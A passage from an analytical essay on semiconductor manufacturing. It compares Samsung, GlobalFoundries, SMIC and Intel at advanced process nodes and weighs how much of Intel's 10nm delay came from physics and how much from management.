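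The largest known order is from Tesla, in a deal worth $16.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. In July 2026 Samsung finished the design of its version of Tesla's AI5 chip, which it will make on its 2nm process in Taylor, Texas (Nam 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). TSMC is also making a version, and its design was ready several months earlier (Shilov 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*). Tesla will soon be able to compare the two foundries on nearly the same product, though outsiders may never see the yields.

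Samsung's recovery owes a lot to TSMC's shortage of capacity. Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung in December because TSMC's 2nm lines were full (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). Qualcomm discussed moving some of its flagship processors back to Samsung in September, but the two companies had not yet settled price or yield (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist*). Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, wrote in October that yield and stable output in Texas would decide whether the new orders led to a wider recovery.

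Samsung adopted EUV before TSMC and nanosheets well before it, but was still trying to prove its yields in late 2026. If the lack of new tools had been Intel's main problem, Samsung should have done much better. Buying a machine early gives a company more time to learn how to use it, but the early machine is less reliable, and there are fewer suppliers and customers to help find the faults.

### GlobalFoundries stops at 14nm

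GlobalFoundries, which is owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment company Mubadala, took over AMD's factories in 2009. It licensed its 14nm process from Samsung, then bought IBM's chip factories and hired IBM's development teams to build its own 7nm process. On 27 August 2018 it stopped all work on 7nm and its research on 5nm and 3nm.

GlobalFoundries' chief technology officer, Gary Patton, said the company stopped 7nm development for financial, not technical, reasons, according to *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018). Any company abandoning a project would prefer that explanation, and the schedule had slipped. In 2016 GlobalFoundries had promised risk production in early 2018, but as of August 2018 its customers were not due to submit their first finished designs until the fourth quarter. Shilov and Cutress concluded that volume production had moved into 2019.

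The design itself looks feasible, though. GlobalFoundries had chosen a gate pitch of 56 nm and a metal pitch of 40 nm, and planned to print the wires with double patterning. These pitches are almost identical to those of TSMC's N7, which was already in volume production. GlobalFoundries would probably have succeeded within a year or so if its owner had kept paying.

GlobalFoundries made too few wafers to spread the cost of development widely. It had one leading-edge factory, which could start 60,000 wafers a month. Suppose, with invented figures, that a node costs $3 billion to develop and stays in production for three years. At full capacity, the factory would make 2.16 million wafers in that time, so development would cost about $1,400 per wafer. For a competitor that made four times as many wafers, it would cost about $350 per wafer.

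Building a second large factory or extending the first, and developing another node or two, would have cost Mubadala a further $10 to 15 billion. It had already spent more than $20 billion on GlobalFoundries in ten years and wanted a profit. GlobalFoundries also could not stop at 7nm, because customers choose a foundry partly for the nodes that will follow. It planned two more versions of 7nm, each with more EUV, and customers would then have expected 5nm and 3nm.

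In *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”*, Patton told Samuel Moore that research costs were rising while fewer customers wanted each new node. He expected about 75% of the market to still be using 12nm or older processes in 2022. GlobalFoundries moved some of its engineers to radio chips and other specialised products and expected to sell its two EUV machines. It planned to cut 900 jobs, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that records large restructurings.

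Leaving the leading edge also hurt revenue. From 2014 to 2019, TSMC's revenue per wafer rose 13%, while GlobalFoundries' fell 2% and SMIC's fell 19%, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. Neither GlobalFoundries nor SMIC offered anything more advanced than 12nm or 14nm. TSMC could put the extra revenue into the next node.

### Fewer companies at each node

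GlobalFoundries was one of many companies to leave. WikiChip's *Technology Node* lists the companies with a factory for leading-edge logic chips at each node:

| Node | 130nm | 90nm | 65nm | 45nm | 32nm | 22nm | 14nm | 10nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 27 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The three at 10nm were Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and in late 2026 they are still the only companies at the leading edge.

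The largest drop in the number of companies came long before 7nm. Eight dropped out between 130nm and 90nm, when factories could print every layer with a single exposure, so multi-patterning cannot have caused those exits. Each generation needed a more expensive factory and more research, and companies with modest sales could no longer justify the cost. Foundries also made leaving easier, since a company that closed its factory could keep designing chips and have TSMC make them. AMD had already designed its first 7nm product for TSMC when GlobalFoundries, its traditional supplier, cancelled its 7nm process.

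The costs that drove these companies out have continued to rise. Intel, Samsung and TSMC made 60% of the semiconductor industry's $146 billion of capital investment in 2021, according to *Moore's Law and Its Practical Implications*, by the Washington research centre CSIS. That is an average of $29 billion each, although Samsung's share included memory chips. GlobalFoundries' total revenue in 2017 was $6.2 billion.

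CSIS calls catching up "an impossible proposition" for chipmakers that fall behind, because they lose the profits that would have paid for the next generation. TSMC nevertheless overtook Intel after trailing it for decades, but unlike GlobalFoundries, it stayed profitable on older nodes throughout.

Rising difficulty can therefore lead a company to quit instead of finishing late, depending on how much money it can afford to lose. Intel could sell 14nm processors at a good profit for years while it fixed 10nm. GlobalFoundries faced a similar technical task with a tenth of Intel's revenue, and quit. Measuring difficulty only by how late new processes arrive underestimates it, because the companies that had the most trouble paying for a new process never released one.

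### SMIC's 7nm processes

SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, because export controls allow ASML to sell only DUV systems to China. But by mid-2022 it was shipping 7nm-class chips made on a process called N+1. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, lost access to TSMC in late 2020 and used SMIC's N+2 process for a phone processor in 2023. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified a third version, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor.

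In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Kirin 9030 and measured it with an electron microscope. Using Bohr's formula, they calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. This is 5% above their figure for TSMC's N6, a later version of N7 that uses EUV on a few layers, and 12% above Intel's 10nm process. TechInsights found N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

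SMIC's method is strikingly close to Intel's at 10nm:

| | Intel 10nm | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 34 nm, quadruple patterning | 32 nm, quadruple patterning |
| Tightest metal pitch | 36 nm, quadruple patterning | 32.5 nm, quadruple patterning |
| Cell height | 272 nm | 228 nm |
| Contacts over the active gate | Yes | Yes |
| Single dummy gate between cells | Yes | Yes |
| Gate pitch to metal pitch above | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |

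The clearest difference is that SMIC's tightest wires appear to be copper, whereas Intel used cobalt. This slightly strengthens the suspicion that cobalt caused some of Intel's defects, but SMIC's better tools and later start could explain its success equally well.

SMIC had no choice about quadruple patterning at this pitch. Double patterning, which would have needed a k1 of 0.252 for Intel's wires, would here need

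32.5 × 1.35 / 193 = 0.227

which is below the physical minimum of 0.25. The next two layers of wire, at 38 and 40 nm, are just within reach of double patterning. The microscope images also show traces of the difficulty. The tightest wires alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nm, the kind of error that quadruple patterning tends to produce, and their trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. The measurements come from a handful of cuts through the chip, so the exact figures are approximate.

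### Yield and cost at SMIC

A teardown cannot measure yield, because phones are sold only with working chips, and SMIC publishes no yield figures. Based on the design, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expected "significant yield challenges" at N+3, mainly because of the fine metal pitch. Ahmad and Wagner similarly conclude that N+3 falls short of TSMC's N6 in cost and maturity.

Huawei's sales do little to narrow the range. The Kirin 9030 is about 140 square millimetres. By the yield formula, 87% of these chips would work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 1. Huawei could sell an expensive phone at any of these yields, particularly since it has no better supplier. For an AI chip of 6 square centimetres, the yields at the same defect densities would be 55%, 5% and 0.2%. The phone therefore shows that SMIC can make N+3 chips in quantity, but not whether it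 can make large ones economically.

SMIC's accounts are no more conclusive. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). But SMIC attributed its better-than-expected revenue to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which generally use much older processes. Profits from these chips could easily be covering losses at 7nm.

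SMIC is also short of capacity. Fifteen Chinese AI chip companies were competing for its 7nm-class production in July 2026, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Low yield would reduce supply, and so would multi-patterning, since each extra exposure takes machine time. But the same shortage could arise at a good yield if SMIC had too few machines. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC's factories were running at 93.7% of capacity and that it was raising prices. Two developments could ease the shortage. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, on government instructions, according to Ahmad and Wagner. A Chinese-made DUV machine of the kind needed for this work has also reportedly entered mass production, according to *Shanghai rises as China's lithography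 hub* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

### Was Intel's target out of reach with DUV?

SMIC's chips show that Intel's 10nm design was physically possible without EUV. Intel had already shown this by 2021, when it was selling large server chips made on a revised version of 10nm. SMIC's chips also show that a second company, with far less experience at the leading edge, could combine finer wires with contacts over the gate and a single dummy gate.

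However, SMIC had several advantages that Intel lacked in 2013. It could take apart TSMC's chips to see which dimensions worked, and it settled on the same 57 nm gate pitch. It also hired people who had done similar work, including Liang Mong Song, a former TSMC research director who had later worked for Samsung and became SMIC's joint chief executive in 2017. SMIC's DUV machines were newer too. It bought its foreign equipment before 2022, so some of it could be years more advanced than anything available when Intel fixed the design of 10nm. Newer machines placed one exposure on top of another more accurately (this accuracy is called overlay), and cutting lines 32.5 nm apart depends heavily on that.

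State support matters because a subsidised company with captive customers can keep producing at a yield that would have ruined Intel's profit margins. By SMIC's standards, Intel might have counted as successful in 2018, when it had working 10nm chips but called the process late because it couldn't make them cheaply enough.

These advantages make SMIC poor evidence that Intel could have met its original date. N+3 arrived about six years after Ice Lake, and SMIC approached it gradually, raising density by only about 27% from N+1 to N+3 over more than three years, while Intel attempted a 2.7-fold increase at once. But SMIC also worked under handicaps Intel never had, including restricted access to foreign design software.

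SMIC's next process could repeat Intel's experience more closely. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's N5, while still using DUV. It would have to reduce the gate pitch to 54 nm, use quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer, and make the cells 13% shorter. They consider each change plausible but expect the combination to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the step to N+3.

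## Intel's later processes, 2021 to 2026

Intel began changing how it developed processes in August 2020, a few weeks after it announced the 7nm delay. Ann Kelleher, who had just taken over process development, described the changes to Cutress in February 2022. Her engineers now assessed the risks in each new process and prepared contingency plans where they thought them necessary. They also worked out how long to maintain an unused fallback and when to switch to it.

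It helps to decide early when to switch to a fallback, because a fallback becomes less attractive the later work on it starts. If a second team had been preparing a simpler version of 10nm since 2015, Intel would have had a viable alternative in 2018. Parallel work is expensive, though, and Kelleher said her plan for catching up needed more money, which Gelsinger was happy to provide.

Other changes made Intel operate more like a foundry. For decades its designers had used Intel's own software. In late 2019 or early 2020, before Gelsinger arrived, Intel started moving to standard process design kits, the files that tell commercial design software what a factory can make. Outside customers needed these kits to use Intel's factories. Kelleher said that Intel's own designers welcomed the change too, because the standard rules changed less from one process to the next. She also wanted engineers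 to learn more from Intel's equipment and materials suppliers, instead of working everything out themselves.

Finally, Intel wanted its processes to be able to accept a new lithography machine late in development. The next such machine was ASML's high-NA EUV model, with a numerical aperture of 0.55. At a k1 of 0.4, its smallest half-pitch is

0.4 × 13.5 / 0.55 = 9.8 nm

so one exposure can print lines about 20 nm apart, compared with 33 nm for the older model. Kelleher aimed to introduce high-NA EUV in 2025, but said Intel was designing its processes to work without it if the machines were late.

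### Five nodes in four years

In July 2021 Gelsinger promised five nodes in four years: Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3, 20A and 18A. (The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre.) Only two of the five were hard steps, because Intel 7 was the last version of 10nm and was almost finished, while Intel 3 and 18A were refinements of Intel 4 and 20A. Intel 4 introduced EUV, and 20A was to introduce both a nanosheet transistor, which Intel calls RibbonFET, and power delivery from the back of the wafer, which it calls PowerVia.

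| Process | Intel's plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 4 | Products in the first half of 2023 | First product in late 2023 |
| Intel 3 | Ready for manufacturing in the second half of 2023 | First server processor in June 2024 |
| 20A | Production in 2024 | Cancelled in September 2024 |
| 18A | Production in late 2024 | Production in the second half of 2025, first products launched in January 2026 |
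| 14A | 2026, on a roadmap from early 2024 | Trial production planned for late 2027, high volume for 2028 |

Intel 3 came closest to its planned date. It used the same kind of transistor as Intel 4 and much of the same wiring, but added denser cells. Unlike Intel 4, it was also used in large server processors. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called the resulting Xeon 6 family one of the fastest-growing products in the company's history. Heavy demand for server processors helped, but Intel could not have met that demand with a process as immature as 10nm was in 2018.

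### Testing backside power on its own

In a conventional chip, power wires and signal wires share the front of the wafer. Power enters at the top and passes down through 15 or more layers of metal to reach the transistors, losing voltage on the way. According to Intel, power wires can take up as much as 20% of the space on the front.

PowerVia moves the power wires to the back of the chip. According to *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech* (Smith, 2023), the factory builds the transistors and signal wires as usual, then bonds a second wafer to the front as a support. It turns the pair over and polishes away almost all of the first wafer's silicon to reach the underside of the transistors. It then builds thick power wires on the back and connects them through tiny vertical channels.

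Finding faults and removing heat become harder. Engineers normally find faults by probing the transistors through the silicon, but the transistors are now buried between two sets of wires. Heat has to escape through the signal wires and the supporting wafer.

Intel regarded PowerVia as the riskier of the two new technologies because Samsung was already making gate-all-around transistors, but no company had put backside power into production. Intel therefore built a temporary process that combined PowerVia with the proven FinFETs of Intel 4, and used it to make a test chip called Blue Sky Creek. AnandTech's *Blue Sky Creek* explains that if PowerVia had failed, Intel could still have released chips with the new transistors and conventional power wiring.

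In the test, the chip's processor cores ran at up to 6% higher frequency than the same cores on Intel 4, and lost 30% less voltage between the power supply and the transistors. Test engineers found all the faults that designers had deliberately hidden in the chip. Defect density was about two quarters behind that of Intel 4, which was already in volume production. The dies measured only 33.2 square millimetres, so even at one defect per square centimetre, 72% of them would have worked. The defect comparison with Intel 4 is therefore better evidence of manufacturing quality than Intel's ability to make working chips.

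Backside power also let Intel widen its tightest metal pitch, which had caused so much trouble at 10nm. With the power wires gone from the front, Intel could increase the pitch from 30 to 36 nm and still make the cells smaller. Cell height fell from 240 to 210 nm at the same gate pitch, which reduced cell area by 12.5%. Samsung had been printing wires at a 36 nm pitch in a single EUV exposure since 2018. Unlike at 10nm, Intel could therefore shrink the cells while making the wires easier to print, though the back of the wafer needed extra work.

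Intel could not learn from the temporary process how PowerVia would behave with nanosheets. It planned to learn that from 20A, which it would use to make a PC processor called Arrow Lake. The later 18A process would refine both technologies.

### The cancellation of 20A

In September 2024 Intel cancelled 20A, moved its engineers to 18A, and left most of Arrow Lake's production to outside manufacturers. In the announcement, which readers reproduced while discussing Chen's *Intel bit off more than it could chew with 18A process node* (2026), Intel said it had expected lessons from the yield of 20A to be "part of the bridge to Intel 18A". It said this was no longer necessary because 18A already had fewer than 0.40 defects per square centimetre.

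Intel learned from building and testing 20A wafers, and skipping volume production avoided the cost of equipping factories for a short-lived process. But engineers learn less from test wafers than from making a product for sale for a year, as TSMC did with N7+ before N5 reached customers. After the cancellation, 18A became the first process in which Intel had to make nanosheets and backside power work together in volume production.

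### Trouble with 18A

Gelsinger left in December 2024, and Tan replaced him in March 2025. Tan later said 18A yields were quite poor when he took over, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, explained the problem at an investor conference in June 2026: "We tried to do too much at once." Krzanich had said much the same about 10nm in 2018. Intel had also been trying to improve transistor speed and yield at the same time. These aims conflict because a change that makes transistors faster can introduce new defects, and engineers cannot easily tell which of several recent changes has lowered the yield. After Gelsinger left, Zinsner and his fellow interim chief executive put the head of operations, Naga Chandrasekaran, in charge of the problem. His team fixed the performance first and then worked only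 on yield. According to Herald Business, Zinsner said yields still rose and fell for a few months before improving steadily.

Zinsner's account explains how Intel could report 0.40 defects per square centimetre in September 2024 and Tan could still find poor yields six months later. At that defect density, the yield formula gives 67% for a chip of one square centimetre, which would be respectable a year before volume production. But defect density counts only fatal flaws. A chip without them can still be too slow or use too much power to sell, and if performance was unstable, many may have been. Intel's 2024 figure could also have come from its best wafers. In July 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) described a report that Intel had only recently stopped yields from varying between wafers and was producing up to 15,000 wafers a month.

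Zinsner gave most of the credit for the improvement to Intel's decision, after Tan arrived, to share more of its data with equipment suppliers. He said this made "a dramatic difference" and that Intel first had to overcome resistance among its own staff. In 2022, Kelleher had described closer work with suppliers as one of her successful reforms. Both may be right, since Intel could have listened to its suppliers without showing them its yield data. But suppliers can't do much to fix defects without seeing the data on them, so Kelleher's reform was probably incomplete for most of the time Intel was developing 18A.

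### How good is a 70% yield?

On 18 November 2026 Tan said that 18A yield was "now at 70%". *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Tan did not say which measure of yield he meant. 凤凰网 points out that people in the industry usually use "yield" to mean the share of chips that pass basic electrical and functional tests. The share that Intel can sell at a good price may be lower, because some of those chips will miss their speed or power targets.

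He did not give the size of the chip either. Gelsinger had complained about this habit in an earlier dispute over 18A, writing that nobody who quotes yield percentages without the die size understands yield (heise online's *Intel's ex-chief Gelsinger comments on controversy over 18A yield*). The yield formula bears him out:

| Chip area | Defects per cm² at 70% yield | Defects per cm² at 85% yield |
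|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm² | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1 cm² | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2 cm² | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The 85% column matters because the investment bank KeyBanc put 18A yield at that level. TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) reported the bank's note in July 2026, four months before Tan gave a lower figure. The two figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same chip. Tan had said in May that yields were rising by 7 to 8% a month (TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026)). If he meant relative growth and the pace held until November, the yield in July was only a little over 50%. KeyBanc may have had a much smaller chip in mind, or a looser definition of a working one. Otherwise its figure was wrong. Tan's figure is vague but deserves more trust, because TechNews took KeyBanc's from a website that had taken it from social media users.

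Intel's costs suggest the same conclusion as Tan's figure. The company said in July that the main version of Panther Lake, its first 18A processor for PCs, had become about 50% cheaper to make since January. Production was about 25% above target in the second quarter. But Zinsner did not expect yields high enough for strong profit margins until nearly the end of 2027, two years after volume production began. By the cost standard Krzanich applied to 10nm in 2018, 18A was still partly unfinished throughout its first year in production.

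Intel could start selling early because it again kept the difficult parts small. Panther Lake uses 18A only for the tile with the processor cores. Clearwater Forest, the first 18A server processor, has up to 288 cores, spread over many tiles that Intel stacks in one package.

### 18A and TSMC's N2

TSMC's N2 entered volume production within months of 18A.

| | Intel 18A | TSMC N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned production | Late 2024 | 2025 |
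| Volume production | Second half of 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Transistor | Nanosheet | Nanosheet |
| Power wiring | Back of the wafer | Front of the wafer |
| Estimated density | 238 | 313 |
| Outside demand in late 2026 | First customer signed, for 18A-P | More than TSMC could supply |

TechInsights published these density estimates, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, before either process was on sale. They are for each company's densest cells, which fast processors use sparingly, so they probably exaggerate the practical difference. Even so, Intel's process looks closer in density to TSMC's N3 than to N2.

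Intel did get ahead of TSMC in one respect, backside power. In 2023 Intel expected to have it at least two years before its competitors, and TSMC was then planning its own version for late 2026 or early 2027. Delays later took about a year off Intel's lead. Intel combined nanosheet transistors and backside power in 18A, while TSMC introduced nanosheets in N2 and left backside power for A16. TSMC kept its date for N2 and Intel missed its date for 18A, but their first nanosheet chips still arrived at about the same time. This is a real recovery in timing for Intel, which was about a year behind with a comparable product in the 10nm and N7 generation.

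Customers have been slower to return. In November 2026, Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A but did not name it. According to Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, Intel's technology chief then said the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version that accepts 18A designs and had entered risk production in June. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P, and Intel did not explain why it did not count that deal as the first.

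The process may lack customers for reasons other than its quality. Tom's Hardware notes that Intel began work on 20A and 18A well before it decided to become a foundry, and may have optimised them for its own processors. Processes optimised that way are less useful to a company that needs dense cells for a phone chip. Outside designers also have to commit to a process years before they receive chips, and in 2022 or 2023 few had reason to trust Intel's dates.

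### 14A

Intel's next process, 14A, uses improved versions of 18A's nanosheets and backside power, so Zinsner expects it to be "a lot easier." The main new element is high-NA EUV, which Intel plans to use in production for the first time. According to *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026), Intel was still working with ASML to prepare the machines in October 2026. Kelleher's target of 2025 was therefore about as optimistic as ASML's early dates for ordinary EUV.

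In July 2026 Tan said that 14A's defect density and transistor performance were both better than 18A's had been at the same stage of development. Zinsner said in Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* that Intel had not seen such performance since 22nm, the last process it delivered on its old schedule. Intel also released version 0.9 of the design kit in October, as promised. This version is nearly final and lets customers begin designing products.

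These are Intel's own comparisons, and it has published no defect densities for 14A. Doing better than 18A at the same stage is also an easy standard to meet, given what Tan found in 2025. Intel was just as confident about 18A in September 2024. The missing evidence will come from production, which Intel plans to start on a trial basis in the second half of 2027 and at high volume in 2028. BlueFin Research Partners, an equity research firm, does not expect volume production until 2029, according to TechNews' *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產* (2026).

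For a while it was unclear whether Intel would build 14A. In 2025 Tan told employees that there were "no more blank checks" and that investment in 14A would depend on confirmed customer commitments (*Intel struggles with new 18A process as it cuts workers*). In the second quarter of 2026 Intel committed to high-volume production, citing progress with outside customers and greater demand for its own products. It had not announced a large outside customer by then, and Blackwood found none in its October results. 中财网's *英特尔18A良率提升成本下降 获微软订单股价反弹* (2026) reports that Tesla has chosen 14A for a large factory project, but the two companies have not completed an agreement. Intel therefore seems to have relaxed Tan's condition once demand for AI servers made its own processors scarce.

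### The cost of the recovery

Intel's factories are still losing money, though less each quarter:

| Quarter of 2026 | Foundry revenue | Operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.4 billion | $2.4 billion | 44% |
| Second | $5.8 billion | $2.1 billion | 36% |
| Third | $6.7 billion | $1.9 billion | 28% |

Intel's foundry business lost $6.4 billion in the first three quarters of the year, almost as much as the $7 billion loss that Gelsinger had to explain in April 2024. *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (Lapedus, 2026) gives the figures for the first half, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) gives the loss for the third quarter. Intel now expects the business to break even at least a quarter before its target of late 2027.

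Almost all of this revenue comes from Intel itself. Outside customers paid $411 million in the third quarter, about 6% of the total. The size of the loss therefore depends on the prices that Intel's factories charge its product groups, and higher prices would move the loss from the factories to those groups. The trend in the loss is more informative than its size, because it is consistent with the falling cost of 18A chips.

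Capital spending was much larger than the losses. Intel said in July 2026 that its spending on equipment and factory space in the United States from 2021 to 2026 was approaching $100 billion. It expected to spend more than $20 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. Intel would have needed new factories even if 10nm had been on time, so only part of this spending was a cost of catching up. But its annual research budget had fallen to $13.8 billion by 2025, less than in 2021.

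Intel could no longer pay for all of this from its profits. In 2025 the US government invested $8.9 billion for a 10% stake and Nvidia invested $5 billion for 4%, according to Parameter's *intel intc stock chipmaker rallies after beating q3 earnings estimates*. The Japanese investment company SoftBank also bought shares. That year Intel cut its workforce from 124,100 to 88,400. In 2026 it raised another $23 billion by selling shares to the public, bringing the total, excluding SoftBank's investment, to almost $37 billion. Intel might have had to give up leading-edge manufacturing, as GlobalFoundries did, without the profits from its older processors and, later, a government that wanted advanced chips made in the United States.

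### A partial recovery

Intel introduced EUV, nanosheets and backside power in about three years, and reached the market with nanosheets at the same time as TSMC. If physics alone had stopped it at 10nm, it should have kept falling further behind as the dimensions shrank. There was no hard limit at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, or at twice that density. Better machines helped, but they cannot account for the whole recovery, because Intel already had EUV machines when its 7nm process failed.

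Intel's troubles with 18A suggest that poor management was not its only problem. Kelleher began her reforms in 2020, and Intel had new chief executives in 2021 and 2025. If Intel had lacked only good management, 18A should have arrived on time. But it ran into trouble four years after the reforms began, even though Intel had tested the riskiest part of the process separately.

Zinsner would reply that Intel hadn't really changed until Tan arrived. In *Intel @ BOFA Global Tech Conference 2026* (Keating, 2026), he argues that Intel's technology was never the problem and that its poor execution came from its culture. The resistance to sharing data supports his view, as does the steady rise in yields after 2025. But yields normally rise once a factory starts volume production, and nobody can say how quickly 18A's yields would have risen under Gelsinger. Zinsner was also finance chief for most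 of Gelsinger's tenure, so he has some interest in presenting 2025 as a turning point.

Intel's record best fits the idea that difficulty made mistakes more damaging. The company did well with Intel 3, which changed little, and badly with 18A, which combined two large changes after Intel had removed the step between them. If 14A stays on schedule, it will fit this pattern too, because it reuses most of what Intel learned from 18A.

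Intel's transistor density still grew slowly during the recovery. By TechInsights' estimate, it rose about 2.4-fold from the 10nm process in 2019 to 18A in 2025, or one doubling roughly every five years. TSMC, which had no comparable crisis, doubled its density every 4.3 years over nearly the same period. The estimates are rough, and Intel gave up some density for chip speed, but fixing its management evidently did not bring back the two-year doubling of the years before 2014.

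## How much of the delay was physics and how much was Intel

Intel's record alone is weak evidence for any of the three explanations, so the table also includes the other companies' processes. The density step is the change in density from the same company's previous main node, unless noted otherwise. A technique counts as new if the company had not yet used it in volume production.

| Process | Density step | Lithography | Main new techniques | Delay against plan | Outcome |
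|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14nm | 2.5 to 2.7 | DUV, double patterning | 1: double-patterned wires | Up to a year | Volume production in 2014 |
| Intel 10nm | 2.3 to 2.7 | DUV, quadruple patterning | 4: quadruple-patterned wires, cobalt wires, contacts over the gate, single dummy gate | About 3 years | Laptops in 2019, servers in 2021 |
| Intel 4 | 1.7 to 2.0 | EUV and quadruple patterning | 2: EUV, new copper wiring | 1 to 2 years | Low volume from late 2023 |
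| Intel 18A | 2.4 since 10nm | EUV | 2: nanosheets, backside power | About a year | Yield still rising in late 2026 |
| TSMC N7 | 1.6 to 1.8 | DUV, double-patterned wires | 1: cobalt contacts | None | Phones in 2018 |
| TSMC N5 | 1.5 to 1.8 | EUV on up to 14 layers | 2: EUV on most critical layers, silicon-germanium in the fins | None | Phones in 2020 |
| TSMC N3 | 1.4 to 1.6 | EUV, some multi-patterning | 1: multi-patterning with EUV | Months | One major customer, then a relaxed version |
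| Samsung 7nm | 1.4, by Samsung's count | EUV on a fifth of layers | 1: EUV | Unclear | Phones in 2019 |
| Samsung 3nm | 1.2 to 1.35 | EUV | 1: nanosheets | About a year | Few customers |
| GlobalFoundries 7nm | 2.8 planned | DUV, double-patterned wires | 1: quadruple-patterned fins | Up to a year | Cancelled in 2018 |
| SMIC N+3 | 1.3 since N+1 | DUV, quadruple patterning | Up to 3 of Intel's 4 | No published plan | Phones in 2025 |

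Some of these entries are uncertain. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains that a widely quoted density for N5, 171 million transistors per square millimetre, came from multiplying the density of N7 by TSMC's claimed improvement, not from measuring a chip. The 2.8 for GlobalFoundries, which WikiChip reports, is the company's claim about a process it never finished. Counting new techniques also takes judgement, and complications are easier to find in a process known to have failed.

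### Difficulty alone

This explanation is right only if chips became much harder to shrink at around 100 million transistors per square millimetre, and if the difficulty was great enough to delay any company for years, whatever it chose to build.

Some computing researchers with no obvious stake in Intel have read the delay this way. *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018), a research roadmap, treats Intel's changed plans as a sign of how hard it was to keep pace with Moore's law. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) mentions the 10nm troubles when discussing the law's limits. Both refer to Intel only in passing, and neither compares it with a company making chips at the same density. The roadmap describes the industry as of July 2017, before TSMC had made N7 chips in volume.

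The evidence supports the first premise. Every company that aimed for this density needed quadruple patterning, EUV or both, and GlobalFoundries gave up trying to reach it. Samsung waited for EUV and, according to WikiChip, added an 8nm process to fill the gap when the machines were late.

TSMC's N7 contradicts the second premise, because it arrived on schedule without EUV. TSMC had chosen a slightly easier target, but Intel could have done the same. In an online discussion that began with Nenni, in *Intel vs TSMC in Risk Taking*, one participant wondered how Intel's 10nm would have turned out with wires a little over 40 nm apart, within reach of double patterning. At exactly 40 nm, if the height of the cells grew in proportion, the density would have been

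100.8 × 36 / 40 = 90.7 million transistors per square millimetre

That is almost the same density as N7. It is also 2.4 times the density of Intel's 14nm process, the same improvement Krzanich gave for the previous node. By this rough calculation, Intel could have matched its previous density gain without quadruple patterning for the wires.

### Bad decisions alone

The opposite explanation is right only if Intel would have delivered 10nm on its original date had it made good decisions. Another participant in the same discussion, who had dealt with Intel's processor architects and planners, comes close to this view. He calls the lack of EUV "a red herring", since N7 didn't use it, and thinks management turned a technical problem into a three-year delay.

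TSMC's N7 shows that by 2018 a company could get close to the density of Intel's 10nm without EUV. No company had done so in 2015 or 2016, when Intel first planned to ship 10nm. At the start of 2017, TSMC's best process was only about half as dense.

Cautious projects were late too. Samsung changed little at 3nm except the transistor and was still a year late. In *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, Gwennap expected TSMC's 3nm chips to ship three years after its 5nm chips, with a smaller gain in density than at earlier nodes. Intel would probably have been late under any management, though not by as much.

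### Dividing the delay

Intel's 22nm process entered production in 2011. At the old pace of one node every two years, 10nm was due in 2015. TSMC brought the first process of about that density into volume production in 2018, and Intel followed with laptop chips in 2019 and server chips in 2021. By this count, about three years of the delay were common to the whole industry, and one to three more were Intel's own.

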